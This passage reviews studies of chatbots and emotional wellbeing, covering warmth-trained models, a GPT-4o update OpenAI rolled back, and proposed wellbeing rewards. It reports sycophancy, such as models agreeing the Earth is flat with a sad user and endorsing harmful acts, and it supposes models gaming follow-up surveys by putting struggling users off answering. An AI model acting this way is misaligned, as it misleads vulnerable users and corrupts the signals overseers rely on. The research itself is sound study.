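*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared 334 people who talked to a chatbot with 193 who wrote journal entries on the same topics. People were happier after talking to the chatbot than after journaling, especially when the topic was a painful one such as guilt or depression. The chatbot tended to echo the user's tone while staying a little more positive, and users gradually moved towards its tone. Journaling is a demanding comparison because it also gives people time to put a problem into words. But the researchers measured happiness just after the session, so the finding concerns momentary mood. Writing about guilt might feel worse at first but help more later.

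Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 participants to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either using Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or playing word games. Social health and relationships did not differ significantly between the groups. Because word games took the same time but provided no company, the trial could have detected a sizeable benefit or harm from companionship. With fewer than 100 people in each group, it could easily have missed a small one.

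*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in which all 981 participants used ChatGPT. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Across all conditions, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end.

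That last result attracted much of the attention, but the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so lonely people may simply have talked to ChatGPT more. The trial can compare a neutral voice with an engaging one, but it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT left people lonelier than four weeks without it.

In OpenAI's accompanying usage analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues applied automated classifiers to over 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. An average over hundreds of ordinary participants can therefore look reassuring even if a few people are in serious trouble.

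### One model made warmer or colder

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest of these trials to varying emotional training. Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute used a single model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and adjusted how far it sought a relationship with the user. Relationship-seeking replies use humour, express simulated emotions, claim experiences the model hasn't had and show a personal interest in the user.

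The adjustment started with synthetic data. Three language models wrote test cases that each contained a relationship-seeking reply and a cooler alternative. The researchers then trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that they add to the model's internal activations while it reads and writes:

new activation = original activation + λ × steering vector

Setting λ to +1 makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, setting it to −1 makes the model formal and distant, and setting it to 0 leaves its usual behavior unchanged. The rest of the model stays the same, so the replies each group of users gets differ in manner but draw on the same knowledge and are nearly as fluent. In a preliminary study, 297 people noticed the difference and found that the replies remained coherent.

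In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss personal and emotional matters and half to debate government policy.

The results separate measures that a single approval rating would mix together:

| Measure | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
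|---|---|
| How engaging the model seemed in the first session | 11 points higher out of 100 |
| How engaging it seemed in the twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| Helpfulness | No reliable difference |
| Mood after a conversation | 2.5 points higher, with a shrinking benefit |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
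| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference (0.00 standard deviations) |
| Social health after four weeks | No reliable difference (0.04 standard deviations) |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of warmth on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so warmth had at most a tiny average effect. Users liked the warmer models, felt better after talking to them, and were more inclined to seek such companionship again, but their emotional health was no better a month later.

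Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "liking" and "wanting", terms from research on addiction. They classified 23 percent of participants as wanting the AI more over the month while liking it less. Relationship-seeking models produced about one additional case for every 23 people (roughly 4 percentage points), and one for every 11 among people who had a warm model and also talked about emotional matters. These patterns come from participants' ratings of how sad they felt at the end of each week and how likeable and engaging they found the model after each conversation, not from diagnoses of dependence.

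Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, apparently because the model's displays of feeling put people off. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model behaved like their Llama at about λ = 0.28, partway to the level at which attachment peaked.

After a month of conversations, participants who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who had debated policy. To check whether this was harm or a missed benefit, the researchers looked at another 1,506 people, who had talked to the AI only once, at the beginning of the month. Their emotional health was about the same as that of the people who had discussed emotional topics, while the policy debaters did better. This comparison is weaker because the researchers recruited the single-conversation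 group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. Still, the result fits the advice trial, where talking about problems had no lasting advantage over talking about hobbies. Some of the same researchers worked on both trials, so a replication by a different group would help.

The null result on health is limited evidence for a developer who trains on emotional data. The steering vector came from examples that contrast warm company with cool assistance, whereas ESConv and Therabot's dialogues are meant to teach the difference between skilful and clumsy support. The vector also made the model more sycophantic, so the groups differed in more than friendliness. Kirk and colleagues say their trial resembles using a general chatbot for emotional support and doesn't represent AI trained for therapy.

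### Personal details in the prompt

A chatbot can also seem more caring, without additional training, because it remembers a user's circumstances. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied 992 people who asked a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The model had summaries of the earlier conversations in one condition, a description of the participant based on a long survey in another, and no personal information in the third.

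Personalisation affected how participants shared information and responded to advice, but their views of how competent, useful and close to them the AI was changed mostly with repeated use, whether or not the model knew anything about them. This agrees with Kirk and colleagues, who also gave half of their participants a model with a memory and found no effect on emotional or social health.

The DeepMind study mainly examines closeness, overreliance, disclosure and regret, so it provides little evidence about wellbeing, and five days would be too short to measure a lasting change. In its pilot, the researchers noticed the model escalating the emotional content of some conversations, which is relevant to anyone who trains a model to be empathic. They rewrote the instructions for every condition to prevent this, so the finished trial tests personalisation only with those safeguards in place.

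### A year with companion chatbots

Trials rarely last long enough to measure how a person's life goes, so researchers have mostly had to study this by following people who choose to use chatbots. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters, simulated partners and personas they create themselves. About a year later, 439 of them answered again. The researchers measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

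People who were more engaged with chatbots at the start tended to be more engaged a year later, and people who were more engaged a year later had lower wellbeing. Time spent with other people accounted for much of that second association. Heavier users spent less time with others (standardised coefficient −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (about 0.14). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect association of about −0.02. The researchers interpret this as support for displacement, the idea that hours with a chatbot replace hours with friends.

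Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so they can't show which changed first, and the causation could run the other way. Suppose the woman who lost her job was content and busy when she answered the first survey. By the second, she has been out of work for four months and is unhappy, sees fewer people because her colleagues were most of her company, and talks to a chatbot at night. Her answers would fit the displacement account, although the job loss caused all three changes. Adjusting for her wellbeing in the first survey wouldn't correct for this, because she was still content then.

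One link in the study has the right order in time to suggest cause and effect, but it is close to zero. After the researchers accounted for initial wellbeing and later use, the intensity of someone's chatbot use at the start was not reliably related to their wellbeing a year later (−0.03, p = 0.51). This doesn't show that companion chatbots are harmless. If early use harms people mainly by leading to more use, adjusting for later use would hide the harm.

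The results are also uncertain because 63 percent of the original participants did not return. The researchers used a statistical model to adjust some of their analyses for this selection, but the adjustment rests on assumptions about how the missing people were doing.

### Isolating the training

The studies in the table measured effects on different scales and in different populations, so a larger effect size doesn't mean a better chatbot.

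| System | Training or prompting | Sample | Comparison | Duration | Outcome and effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Fine-tuned on expert-written therapy dialogues | 210 adults with symptoms | Waiting list | 8 weeks | Depression lower by 0.85–0.90 SD as published |
| Flourish | Workflow over several language models | 486 students | Waiting list | 6 weeks | Positive affect higher by 0.33 SD; loneliness β = −0.03; belonging β = 0.04 |
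| GPT-4o | Prompted to give personal advice | 2,302 UK adults | GPT-4o on hobbies | One conversation, then 2–3 weeks | Wellbeing score lower by 0.09 at once; no reliable difference later |
| General chatbot | No special training tested | 527 adults | Journaling | One session | Happier just afterwards |
| Replika | Commercial companion | 183 adults | Word games | 21 days | No significant difference in social health |
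| ChatGPT | Voice and topic varied | 981 adults | Other voices and topics | 28 days | Personal topics: slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Steering vector from synthetic pairs | 2,028 UK adults | Same model steered the other way | 4 weeks | Emotional health 0.00 SD; social health 0.04 SD, not reliable |
| Personalised model | Personal details in the prompt | 992 adults | No personal details | 5 days | Closeness driven mainly by repeated use; wellbeing not a main outcome |
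| Character.AI | Users' own choice of chatbot | 439 at follow-up | None assigned | About 12 months | Indirect association with wellbeing of −0.02 to −0.03 |

(SD stands for standard deviation, and β for a standardised coefficient.)

None of these studies randomly assigned users to versions of one model that differed only in their emotional training data. Only one system in the table has documented training on expert support dialogues, and it was compared with a waiting list. The trials with stricter comparisons tested general models or changed something other than that kind of training.

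*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a two-week, double-blind trial of Woebot, a chatbot that delivers guided self-help. Half of the 160 participants used the existing version, which follows written rules, and half used a version with generative AI added. The researchers chose the existing version as the control so that the generative component would be the only difference. Because the trial was double-blind, participants' hopes and expectations were much less of a problem than in trials that use a waiting list as the control. A trial of emotional training could follow the same principle by using the model without that training as the control.

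Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a purpose-built therapy chatbot, to ordinary ChatGPT or to a group that only filled in questionnaires. This design lets researchers compare each chatbot with no chatbot, and the two chatbots with each other. Even if the specialised chatbot did clearly better, the trial would not show why, because two products can differ in their underlying model, instructions and interface as well as in their training. The pilot had about 60 people in each group, which could also be too few to detect a modest difference between two chatbots that both help.

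## How training for warmth can reduce accuracy and increase agreement

The trials measured how users felt and fared, but most did not check whether the chatbot told them the truth. Kirk and colleagues noticed that the steering vector that made Llama warmer also made it more sycophantic. Whether warmth has to come with sycophancy depends partly on what "warm" means, because people use the word for several things a reply can do.

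### Warmth, empathy, validation and endorsement

Suppose the woman with the retirement savings writes, "Every rejection makes me feel sick, so I've stopped applying. I'll live on my retirement savings. At least I won't pay tax on them while I'm out of work." She is probably wrong about the tax, because withdrawals from an ordinary retirement account usually count as taxable income in the United States.

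| | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Makes the chatbot seem friendly and well-intentioned | "I'm really glad you told me." |
| Empathy | Shows a grasp of what she feels and responds to it | "It sounds as if each rejection brings back the day you lost your job." |
| Validation | Treats the feeling as understandable | "Anyone would dread opening those emails." |
| Endorsement | Agrees with her belief or plan | "You're right about the tax, and living on your savings makes sense." |

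A good reply could be warm, empathic and validating, then tell the user that she will probably owe tax and ask how long the money would last. Unlike warmth, empathy and validation, endorsement depends on whether she is right. A reply can also endorse her belief without any warmth, as in "Correct, no tax is due."

Sycophancy means endorsing something the evidence doesn't justify, so telling a user that her dread is understandable isn't sycophantic. But many common phrases are ambiguous. "That makes complete sense" could refer to her dread or her plan, and a model trained on thousands of such replies may not learn to distinguish the two.

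### Five models retrained to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether models that learn a warmer style also make more mistakes. They selected 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations donated by users, and balanced them across factual, creative, technical, advice and other requests. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies to be warmer while keeping the meaning, content and accuracy the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

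The researchers define warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions. The rewriting added expressions of empathy, validating language, informal wording and words such as "we". Because the training combined warmth, empathy and validation, the experiment can't show which of them caused the results.

Each original model and its warm counterpart answered 500 questions from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and medicine (MedQA). They also answered 125 questions on conspiracy theories and other disinformation from part of a fourth test, MASK. The models answered in their own words. GPT-4o marked the answers, and human annotators checked a sample.

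The original models were wrong between 4 and 35 percent of the time, depending on the test. The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average increase of 7.43 points.

The researchers then added a sentence about the user to each question. In their example, a user who has been feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

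| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 |
| A remark about how much or how little is at stake | 7.42 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last rows reflect a general loss of accuracy as well as sycophancy, because warm models already made about 7 points more errors on the plain questions. Sadness widened that gap by about 4.5 points, and a false belief widened it by about 4. Happiness and anger made no reliable difference. The effect of sadness is a problem for emotional support because the people most likely to need it are often sad.

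### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

In the abstract, the researchers say that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. That range can't refer to averages across all five models, because most of the averages in the table are below 10 and none is close to 30. The paper doesn't explain the range, but it probably refers to the more affected models under the more difficult conditions. In a chart of results for individual models, the scale for Qwen-32b extends to a loss of 25 points, while the scale for GPT-4o stops at 6.

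A better estimate of the typical increase in error rate is therefore about 7 percentage points on a plain question and about 12 when the user is sad. The relative increase, which averaged 60.3 percent across the tests, sounds larger because the original models made few errors on some of them. For example, a rise in error rate from 5 to 10 percent is only 5 percentage points but doubles the number of errors.

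The claim also became more modest before publication. The title of Ibrahim and colleagues' 2025 preprint stated that training for warmth "makes" models less reliable, while the title published in *Nature* states that it "can reduce accuracy".

### Ruling out other explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone, so the researchers checked several alternatives.

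Training for warmth did not seem to make most of the models less capable in general. Only Llama-8b did worse on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, losing 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The training did not seem to weaken the models' safeguards either, since warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.

Warm replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies tended to contain more errors. The error rate was 0.32 points higher for every 100 fewer characters, so the 143-character difference would explain about half a point. After adjusting for length, the gap in error rates was still 6.99 points.

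The most important check was "cold" fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of the conditions. If the conversations or fine-tuning itself had caused the warm models' extra errors, the cold models should have made them too.

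The researchers also instructed the same three models to be warm, instead of training them to be. Accuracy often fell, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than with training. It fell most when users stated a false belief, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b.

Together, these checks make a strong case that something about the warm replies caused the errors, but two weaknesses remain. First, cold replies are also more concise than warm ones and may keep the facts more prominent. Second, the researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. Even if all 50 were accurate, up to about 6 percent of the rest could plausibly contain altered facts (when a sample shows no errors, the usual upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size). Some warm models may therefore have learned from slightly worse information as well as a warmer style.

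### A rebuttal

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the damage comes mainly from a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests. The researchers rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset with 15,870 conversations, almost ten times as many as Ibrahim and colleagues used. They also added a version that kept ChatGPT's original replies, which Ibrahim and colleagues had not tested. If warmth were the main cause, training on the original replies should have done much less harm than training on warm ones.

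It didn't. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the three factual tests that the two papers share.

| Test | Replies in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Original | −2 | −5 | −14 | −7.0 |
| | Warm | −6 | −9 | −5 | −6.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Original | −9 | −9 | −3 | −7.0 |
| | Warm | −9 | −6 | −2 | −5.7 |
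| MedQA | Original | −2 | −3 | −10 | −5.0 |
| | Warm | −3 | −4 | −9 | −5.3 |

On average, training on the warm replies reduced accuracy no more than training on the originals. This seriously challenges the idea that warmth itself makes a model less accurate, but it doesn't explain why cold fine-tuning on ShareGPT conversations did not reduce accuracy.

The choice of models may partly explain the different results. At least two of the models in the rebuttal have 8 billion parameters, and Ibrahim and colleagues saw a general loss of knowledge only in their 8-billion-parameter model, on which they didn't run the cold comparison. The original replies may also have contributed. ShareGPT dates from 2023, so its replies probably came from early versions of ChatGPT, and a newer model trained to imitate them could get worse whatever the tone. Cold rewriting may have removed some of their padding and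 vagueness. The test formats also differed, since the rebuttal used multiple-choice questions for medicine and misconceptions, which give the model less room to soften an answer.

The rebuttal is weaker on sycophancy. On its sycophancy test, the three models gave a non-sycophantic answer only 3.7 to 6.4 percent of the time before any training. They had little room to become more sycophantic, so the test could not have detected much of an increase from warmth training.

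One result in the rebuttal even suggests that tone matters. Shi and colleagues trained some versions of three models to be warm everywhere and others to adapt their tone to the task. They tested both on MASK, the source of the disinformation questions, which also tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states to be true. With both datasets, the always-warm version of each model did worse than the adaptive one. For Llama with ShareGPT, the always-warm version scored 42 percent and the adaptive version scored 70 percent.

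The two papers are compatible if fine-tuning on unsuitable conversations can damage a small model whatever their tone, and a uniformly warm style also makes a model more likely to agree with users. Testing this would require training the larger models on original, cold and warm versions of the same replies, then giving them questions from sad users with false beliefs.

### Keeping warmth and accuracy together

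Even if training for warmth often reduces accuracy, developers may be able to avoid the loss by choosing different examples. Shi and colleagues built a second dataset of 4,803 examples that resemble the tasks in their tests. In its adaptive version, GPT-4o wrote direct replies to mathematics, logic and legal questions, professional replies to medical and safety questions, firm replies to users seeking agreement, and warm replies to people who wanted emotional support. Only 16.7 percent of the examples were warm.

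Training on this dataset did much less unintended damage than training on ShareGPT had. With Llama, the adaptive version raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7 to 9.6 percent and the share of safe replies by 8 points, but it also caused losses elsewhere, including 11 points on a programming test. Some of the improvement is to be expected because the training examples resemble the test questions, and the model's answers were still sycophantic more than 90 percent of the time, which is a terrible result.

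Instructions can help too, at least with some models. When the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the warm instructions from the *Nature* paper, its score on TriviaQA fell from 73.2 to 62.0 percent, which supports the original finding. When they told it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts, its score was higher than with any of their other instructions. But none of the instructions changed sycophancy much.

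In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that four small models could become warmer without getting worse at refusing harmful requests if the training conversations paired difficult users with warm, calming replies. The models' general knowledge scores still fell slightly.

These methods sort messages by task, which works less well when one message contains several tasks. The woman's message about her savings contains a request for comfort, a financial plan and a mistake about tax. An adaptive model needs to respond warmly to the request and directly to the mistake in the same reply. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. ESConv offers few labelled examples of that kind, because Liu and colleagues omitted "challenging" from its list of strategies.

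The *Nature* experiment also doesn't show how today's chatbots behave. All five of its models date from 2024, and the researchers made them warmer mainly by fine-tuning them on rewritten replies. Companies with larger training programmes may also reward accuracy. However, the training conversations were ordinary, and Ibrahim and colleagues think more intimate data could have had a stronger effect.

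The tests used questions with correct answers, but people seeking support often ask questions without a clear one, such as whether they were right to shout at their sister. The researchers report early evidence that warm models are also more likely to wrongly affirm users who ask for personal advice, but they didn't measure how this affects users.

### What agreement does to the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. (The lead researcher is Myra Cheng of Stanford, not the Cheng behind MultiESC.)

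In one example quoted by The Decoder, someone left rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that the person's intention to clean up was commendable and that it was unfortunate the park had no bins.

The widely quoted result is that models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. This figure seems to be an average of three differences in percentage points:

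- On 3,027 general requests for advice, models endorsed the user's action 48 points more often than humans, who did so 39 percent of the time.
- On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had blamed the poster, models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. The human rate was zero because the researchers had selected posts with that verdict.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, models endorsed the action in 47 percent of cases.

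For the advice requests and the harmful actions, these rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. A typical model gave 885 such replies to the 3,027 requests for advice, so the 48-point difference is based on less than a third of its replies. Models clearly endorse users often, but the exact size of the gap depends on which replies are counted.

Three randomised experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effect on users. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which Reddit readers had blamed the poster, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as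 the opposite.

Participants then answered on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the average difference between those who got agreement and those who got disagreement.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated author varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise, put things right or change | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

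When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those the AI had disagreed with apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those it had agreed with. Yet participants rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the experiments on tone and on real conflicts, they also trusted the agreeable AI more and were 13 percent more inclined to consult it again about similar problems.

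The first experiment also tested warmth separately from endorsement. Half the replies had the tone of a close friend and half were neutral and machine-like. Endorsement had a large effect on whether participants thought they were right and whether they wanted to make amends, while tone had no significant effect on either. If this holds more widely, a friendly tone does not itself harm users' judgement, and making a chatbot colder would help little if it still agreed with everyone.

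Participants trusted a reply less when they were told an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgements just as much. In *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Parshall suggests that people may take agreement from a computer more seriously because they see it as objective. The experiment gives this idea mixed support. Agreement had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective, but not on those who were told it was an AI.

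The main limitation is that the experiments had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as agreement. Part of the difference between conditions may therefore come from the chatbot telling some people their behaviour was unjustified, rather than flattering others. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may not have been in the wrong.

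"Dependence" in the paper's title is also a strong word for what the researchers measured, mainly trust and a stated intention to use the AI again. Emotional reliance involves harm to a person's life or relationships, and a single session can't show that. The experiments are good evidence that agreement changes what people think and intend right after a conversation, including about their own disputes, but the researchers didn't check whether participants later apologized.

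### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

If people rate agreement highly, training a model on their ratings is likely to make it agree more. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The company admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April, staff had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

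The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. An invented example shows how that can happen. A candid reply to the woman about her savings scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9.

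| Weight of main reward and approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Neither reply has changed, and neither has anyone's opinion of it. But with the second set of weights, training makes flattery more likely.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the problem. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released it.

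The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, so a model that had learned to win users' approval would also do well in the trial. RLVER's mood reward has a similar weakness, though with simulated users instead of real ones.

This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company says only that each change may have contributed. It published no experiment that removed the thumbs-up reward and kept the other changes. The explanation is still plausible and fits the ratings in the Stanford experiments. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

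Myra Cheng's team tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the model was already endorsing users far more than people do before the faulty update. The rollback removed the excess but probably not the underlying tendency. There is less evidence on later models. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than three months after the rollback, among its 11 models. According to The Decoder, even the least sycophantic of them endorsed users far more often than humans did. GPT-5 was slightly less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the advice study by Kumar, Zhang and colleagues. This suggests some improvement by August 2025, though not enough to bring GPT-5 down to the human rate.

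## Training for long-term wellbeing instead of immediate approval

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Anderson and colleagues argue that every provider of language models should train and test at least one mode for long-term wellbeing and let anyone choose it.

### The argument for a wellbeing mode

The argument starts from the premise that developers collect preferences by having raters compare replies within a single session, so training favours whatever makes a conversation feel smooth and supportive at that moment. Usage-based pricing and customer-retention targets give developers another reason to favour such replies. The GPT-4o update and the Stanford experiments on agreement fit this premise, although raters' choices also depend on the question, as they did in the advice study.

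Anderson and colleagues claim that what users want to hear frequently differs from what serves them later. They limit the claim to areas such as relationships, moral decisions, habits and long-term goals, and accept immediate preference as a reasonable target for coding or summarising. Part of their evidence comes from press reports. In one, a speculative late-night chat grew over several days into an all-consuming story, and the chatbot kept reinforcing the user's sense of progress while their sleep and eating got worse. Even the user's requests for a sanity check became part of the story. But press reports can't show how common such cases are, so "frequently" is still a guess.

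The remaining premise is that effects on wellbeing, such as regret, progress towards a goal or a repaired friendship, may take weeks to appear, and the company rarely observes them. It trains on ratings and usage instead, because it does observe those.

If all of this is right, current training has an incomplete target. It doesn't follow that developers can train for a better one, and Anderson and colleagues present no model trained this way.

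### Period, interests and role

A developer who wants to train a chatbot for long-term wellbeing must decide over what period to measure wellbeing, whose interests count, and what role the chatbot should play. Anderson and colleagues point out that current training already settles these questions by default. The period ends with the reply, only the current user counts, and the chatbot complies unless a safety rule applies.

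To measure wellbeing over a longer period, they propose judging delayed outcomes, such as clarity, regret and progress towards goals, over a whole series of messages. To account for more people's interests, they would add limits on harm to others and check whether the model challenges some groups of users more than others. For example, if the woman with the retirement savings is married, her husband may also depend on that money, even though he isn't part of the conversation.

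They would leave the role to the user. The replies below are invented answers to her request for help with withdrawing her savings.

| Role | What the user wants | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Concierge | "Do it" | Lists the forms and fills in what it can |
| Collaborator | "Think with me" | Works out with her how long the money would last after tax |
| Coach | "Challenge me" | Asks why she has stopped applying, and suggests one application before any withdrawal |

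Even a chatbot in the concierge role should mention the tax, because a user who chooses that role is not asking for false information. When the chatbot disagrees with the user, Anderson and colleagues want it to explain briefly why, citing the evidence or her own goals, and to let her overrule it or switch roles.

The role a chatbot plays for a user may suit them at first but not later. Anderson and colleagues therefore propose that the system look for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, disrupted sleep or dependence on the chatbot for ordinary decisions. It could then slow the conversation down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants it to take a different role.

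### One regret score for fifty conversations

Suppose the woman has 50 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and the chatbot replies ten times in each. At the end of the month, she rates her regret about how she handled it as 7 out of 10. Some of the 500 replies may have contributed to that regret, but the score doesn't show which. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. The crudest solution is to give every reply the same low reward, including the one that correctly warned her about tax. She may also regret something unrelated to the chatbot, such as spending the month arguing with her sister.

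Data from many users would help, but only slowly. Even if the 50 conversations explained half of the variation in regret between users, and each contributed equally and independently, one conversation would explain only 1 percent, equivalent to a correlation of 0.1. Researchers would need about 780 users for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A single reply would explain 0.1 percent, which would require about 7,800 users. Researchers would also have to find comparable replies, although every user has different conversations.

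Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to get a more useful signal. The easiest is to score each reply for behaviours that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's perspective. This gives immediate feedback, but researchers would still have to show that those behaviours lead to better outcomes, which also hasn't been shown for EPITOME's empathy grades.

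A more expensive option is a value model, which predicts the eventual outcome from the conversation so far. Developers can reward each reply for the change in that prediction. In its simplest form:

bonus = predicted outcome after the reply − predicted outcome before it

If the prediction goes from 4 to 5, then to 3 and finally to 6, the bonuses are +1, −2 and +3. They add up to 2, the difference between the last prediction and the first, so the chatbot can't collect extra reward by upsetting the user and then consoling her. This technique, called potential-based shaping, spreads a late reward over many replies. Anderson and colleagues note that it doesn't help developers decide what the outcome should be.

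The predictions would also have to be accurate. The predictor based on ESConv's ratings was poor at estimating even how people felt right after a chat, and predicting how they will feel a month later is probably harder.

The most expensive option is to compare whole series of conversations and train the model towards those that ended in less regret or greater clarity. Developers then don't have to work out how much each reply contributed to the outcome, but they need outcomes from many people, collected over a long time.

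### Four signals and their weaknesses

Anderson and colleagues would begin by asking consenting users follow-up questions days or weeks later. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate a model and train on them only after validating them, because any signal becomes less reliable once a model is rewarded for improving it.

| Signal | How a model could improve it without helping | What the company would have to collect |
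|---|---|---|
| Follow-up survey | Put unhappy users off answering | Repeated wellbeing scores linked to private conversations |
| Progress on a goal the user stated | Steer users towards easy goals | Details of jobs, debts or relationships, and perhaps proof of progress |
| Regret | Persuade users that a bad decision was right | A record of the decision and what followed, often involving other people |
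| Use that declines once a problem is solved | Be unpleasant enough that people leave | A history of use, and a guess about when the problem ended |

Even before a model learns to exploit it, the survey will overstate wellbeing if users who are doing badly are less likely to answer. Suppose 60 of 100 users are doing well after a month and 40 are doing badly. If half of the first group and a fifth of the second answer, the company gets 30 good answers and 8 bad ones, so 79 percent are good. If the model then learns to write in a way that makes struggling users half as likely to answer, the figure rises to 88 percent, although nobody is better off. Non-response can be very high, as it was in the year-long survey of Character.AI users.

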